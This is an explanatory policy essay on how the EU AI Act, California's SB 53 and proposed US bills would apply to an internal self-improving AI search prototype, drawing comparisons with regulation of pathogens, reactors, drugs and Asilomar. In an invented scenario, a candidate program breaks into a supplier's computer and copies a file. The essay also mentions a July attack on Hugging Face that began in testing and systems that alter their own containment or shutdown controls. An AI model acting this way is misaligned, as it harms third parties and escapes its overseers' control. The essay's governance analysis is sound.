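The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it places the heaviest duties on providers of models in that category. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

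Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Pistillo notes that signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue development only if they find those risks acceptable. They also promise to describe how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which is highly relevant to a self-improving search algorithm.

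These duties apply before release if the company is going to put the model on the EU market. It is much less clear whether they apply to a model that never leaves the company, and Pistillo considers this an open question.

The case for including such a model begins with the Act's definitions. A company "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, which seems to describe giving staff in Dublin access to an internal tool. "Placing on the market" may also be broader than it sounds, because it includes supplying a system free of charge for use in a commercial activity. Pistillo points out that an EU regulation on deforestation treats a trader's use of goods in its own business as commercial. The Act also applies when a company outside the EU runs a system and people inside the EU use the output.

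Covering the system would not achieve much by itself, since a program that searches for faster code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The important duties concern the model. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

The same recital also supports the opposite view. It exempts models used purely for internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties of their own, so neither side could settle the question by quoting this one.

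The research exemptions are a stronger objection:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or on the market.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.

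Pistillo reconciles these rules by excluding testing before internal deployment and including internal deployment itself, unless its only purpose is scientific research. Pistillo may favour a broad reading, having co-written the 2025 Apollo Research study that called for stronger governance of internal deployment, but this reading gives each provision an effect. It leaves open whether a company's research on its next product is "scientific". Google would have had trouble claiming the exemption for AlphaEvolve once the system's scheduling rule was running Google's data centres, because AlphaEvolve was then serving the business as well. A company would have a much stronger claim for a prototype that its developers were still measuring.

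### A prototype that runs for three months

An invented company based in California has engineers in Dublin and revenue of $3 billion. It has trained a language model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and does not sell it. From February to April 2027, it tests a search algorithm that uses the model, rewrites its own code and looks for faster ways to train the next model. In the sixth week, a candidate program breaks into a supplier's computer and copies a file but injures nobody. The company ends the project in May and never releases the search algorithm or the model.

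| Possible duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Obtain permission to train the model or run the search | No; California, New York and the EU require no such permission |
| Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use | Yes in California, because the company trained the model |
| Send California a summary of its assessment of internal risks | Yes, but it may arrive after the project has ended |
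| Publish a report on the new model | No, because the company never releases it |
| Report the break-in to California | Probably not, unless the model also deceived the company in the way SB 53 describes |
| Tell the supplier | Not under these AI laws, though laws on data breaches may require it |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk under the EU Act | Probably not during testing; arguable if staff in Dublin put the results to commercial use |

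The company therefore has to write down how it manages the prototype's risks, but it might not tell the people most affected by the break-in anything. New York's shorter deadline helps only if the break-in counts as a safety incident there.

If the company had been selling the language model in the EU, the systemic-risk duties would already have applied to that model, including its use in the search. If the truck firm rented another company's model to write loading rules, SB 53 would impose no duties on the firm, because the firm has not trained a large model. These laws can impose more duties on a harmless search at a large AI developer than on a dangerous one at a company that rents its model.

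### Bills that would reach further

In the United States, federal AI safety rules for these companies were still largely voluntary in December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes September's White House accord as largely voluntary and reports that Democrats will have a chance to pass binding rules when they take control of Congress in January.

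Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said in a September video, "We need to stop, ban self-improving AI," according to the L.A. Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Later that month he said that the technology he meant did not yet exist, and described it as AI that "can train itself", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

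Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license training as well as deployment, and employees who disabled containment or logging would face criminal penalties. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) takes these details from CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna had shared.

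Khanna does not seem to have introduced the bill yet. On 18 November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described it as a bill he planned to introduce. His office's press releases of 14 and 24 November concern other matters. But he has kept calling for a worldwide pause on recursive self-improvement, and recalled his proposal for one at a hearing reported on 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

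The effect on a search algorithm would depend on the bill's wording. AlphaEvolve does not retrain its model during a run, so it falls outside Khanna's description of AI that trains itself. But it helps train the next Gemini, and a broader definition of recursive improvement could include that. A search that could edit its own scoring program might be changing its objectives, even if it left the model unchanged.

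The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above roughly 10²⁵ operations until a new department had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says the department would monitor these systems throughout their lives. In Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Casar says the bill also bans "AI building AI".

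The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore stop work on such a prototype, but only if someone disclosed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which would make it more likely that the Secretary learned of a prototype. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

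Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore might not cover an attack like the one in July, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

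The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal standards agency track AI's role in building AI, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Office of Rep. Harrigan, a co-sponsor, stresses that companies' participation would remain voluntary. The act could help the government notice self-improvement at companies that cooperate, but it wouldn't require anyone to isolate a prototype.

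| Proposal | Earliest event it would control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act | Training, through licences | Announced, apparently not introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training or modification of large systems | In committee in both chambers |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, in an emergency | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Offering a system to others | In committee |
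| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | None; it would gather information | Proposed |

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Sanders–Casar bill will have the hardest time becoming law, because President Trump opposes rules that could hinder the industry and could veto the bill.

### Where other hazardous research first needs permission

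Sanders's office likens its bill's prison terms, up to 20 years, to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Less extreme comparisons are more useful for deciding when oversight of a prototype should start. US law regulates several kinds of research long before anyone has a product to sell:

| Research | First step that needs permission | Who grants it | Why the rule starts there |
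|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | Possessing a listed organism or toxin | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture | Someone could steal or release the sample |
| Research reactors | Building the reactor | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A bad site or structure is hard to correct later |
| Experimental aircraft | Flying the aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration | In the air, it can endanger people who are not involved |
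| New drugs | Giving the drug to a person | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with an ethics board | The first volunteers could suffer serious harm |

Researchers in these fields don't need a licence merely to have an idea. An engineer can design an aircraft and build it in a garage, and a chemist can usually make a new compound without asking the FDA. The rules begin when the work creates a hazard, or just before people commit themselves to something that will. A reactor's owner must later get a second approval, an operating licence, before running it.

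For pathogens and drugs, Congress made legal duties begin earlier after something went wrong. In 1995 a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail. Congress responded by regulating transfers between laboratories, but a laboratory that already had a dangerous organism could keep it without registering. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and five people died. The next year Congress required laboratories to register before they possessed any organism on the government's list of dangerous organisms. The FBI now checks the people who will have access to them.

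Drug law changed in a similar way. From 1938, a company had to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it, but it could send experimental drugs to doctors with few restrictions. The makers of the American version of thalidomide sent doctors more than 2.5 million tablets while the FDA was still deciding whether to allow sales. The drug caused severe birth defects. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and a company must now send the FDA its plans and animal results before the first human trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

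Thalidomide is a good example of a product causing harm before its release. The FDA had not approved the drug for sale, yet about 20,000 Americans took it. Hugging Face had even less warning in July than those patients, who at least knew that a doctor was giving them a drug.

Early rules can also make research more expensive. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) found that the cost per paper of research on the regulated organisms rose roughly two- to fivefold after the rules changed. Funding also rose sharply in those years, and a field may need time to turn new money into papers, so the rules may not explain the whole increase.

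### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA research is a closer parallel to a new algorithm, because scientists took precautions before they knew whether the work was dangerous. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of work.

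About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the research could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench with good working habits to a sealed building with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, researchers who used a weaker bacterium could work at a lower level of physical containment.

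The NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards, as experiments accumulated without the illnesses people had feared. The current guidelines use different starting points for different risks. Some experiments need approval from a local biosafety committee before they begin. For others, researchers need only notify the committee when they start, and many experiments are exempt. At least two committee members must come from outside the institution. Growing more than 10 litres of culture generally requires extra review, even for some otherwise exempt organisms.

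The 10-litre rule covers increases in scale that leave the organism unchanged, such as going from 5 litres to 50. Scaling up a weak prototype poses the same problem. A laboratory could require a new review when the search reaches a set number of candidates, though nobody has shown what that number should be.

The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its guidelines, but it had no such power over companies that didn't take its money. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city, including work by private firms. The big AI laboratories don't depend on public research grants, so similar guidelines for AI would probably need to be legally binding from the start.

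### Whether the comparison holds for an algorithm

A regulator can list dangerous pathogens such as anthrax because doctors have documented the harm they cause. Nobody has a comparable record for self-improving search algorithms, and one algorithm may be much more dangerous than another with almost identical code because of the language model or network connection it uses.

Lawmakers have used computing power as a substitute for a list, but it works badly for a search. Suppose a language model uses 200 billion of its parameters to produce each token, at about two operations per parameter. Writing 10,000 candidate programs of 5,000 tokens each then takes

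2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10,000 × 5,000 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is one five-millionth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In any case, the threshold counts operations used to train a model, and these only run one. A law that identified dangerous searches by their computing power would need a threshold so low that it also covered a vast amount of ordinary software.

Software also faces fewer physical limits than reactors or pathogens. A reactor stays where its owner built it, and inspectors can count its fuel. A thief who wants a dangerous pathogen has to obtain or make a living sample and keep it alive. But a thief can copy code across a border in seconds and leave the original in place. A powerful language model still needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed, and a regulator could inspect the data centres that contain them. Inspections would help with a search that needs thousands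 of model calls, but much less with one that runs on a single computer.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides because they consider these the closest to AI in how quickly and widely harm can spread and how hard it is to reverse. A pathogen can also change as it spreads, which makes it more similar to a self-modifying system than a reactor is.

Asilomar weakens the objection about unknown hazards. Berg and his colleagues had no list of dangerous recombinant organisms, because nobody had made any that were known to be harmful. They could still say which experiments worried them, contain the work and relax the rules later. But they had decades of experience in handling microbes, could kill the organisms with heat, and could choose to work with a weakened bacterium. An AI laboratory could take a similar precaution by first testing its search algorithm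 with a small language model, though the results might reveal little about what the same algorithm would do with a powerful one.

A regulator can also choose a starting event without a list. The aviation authority restricts the first flights of experimental aircraft, including designs that have never flown, to areas away from dense population. It does this before anyone knows how a particular design might fail, because any aircraft can fall. After a major change, the owner usually has to return the aircraft to a test area. A similar rule for a search algorithm would require engineers to run its first candidates in isolation, and to do so again when they replace its language model or allow it to edit more of its own code.

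Requiring a government permit for each prototype would be much harder to justify. The United States has only about 30 licensed research reactors in operation, while a large company could start that many searches in a morning. Pathogen law is a more practical model because a laboratory registers its premises, people and organisms but doesn't ask the government about every experiment. An AI law could register a laboratory and inspect its isolated machines, then leave most individual runs to a committee with outside members. The law would have to define which laboratories need to register. Based on the computing calculation, that definition would probably be easier to write for developers of large models than for everyone who builds a search.

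The reporting rule for pathogens would also work well for AI. A registered laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must tell the authorities immediately, even if nobody is ill and it later recovers the sample. Under a similar rule for AI, the invented company would have had to report the break-in at its supplier as soon as it found out, without first deciding whether the event showed a catastrophic risk. The rule would need no list of dangerous algorithms, since it would apply only after an incident had happened.
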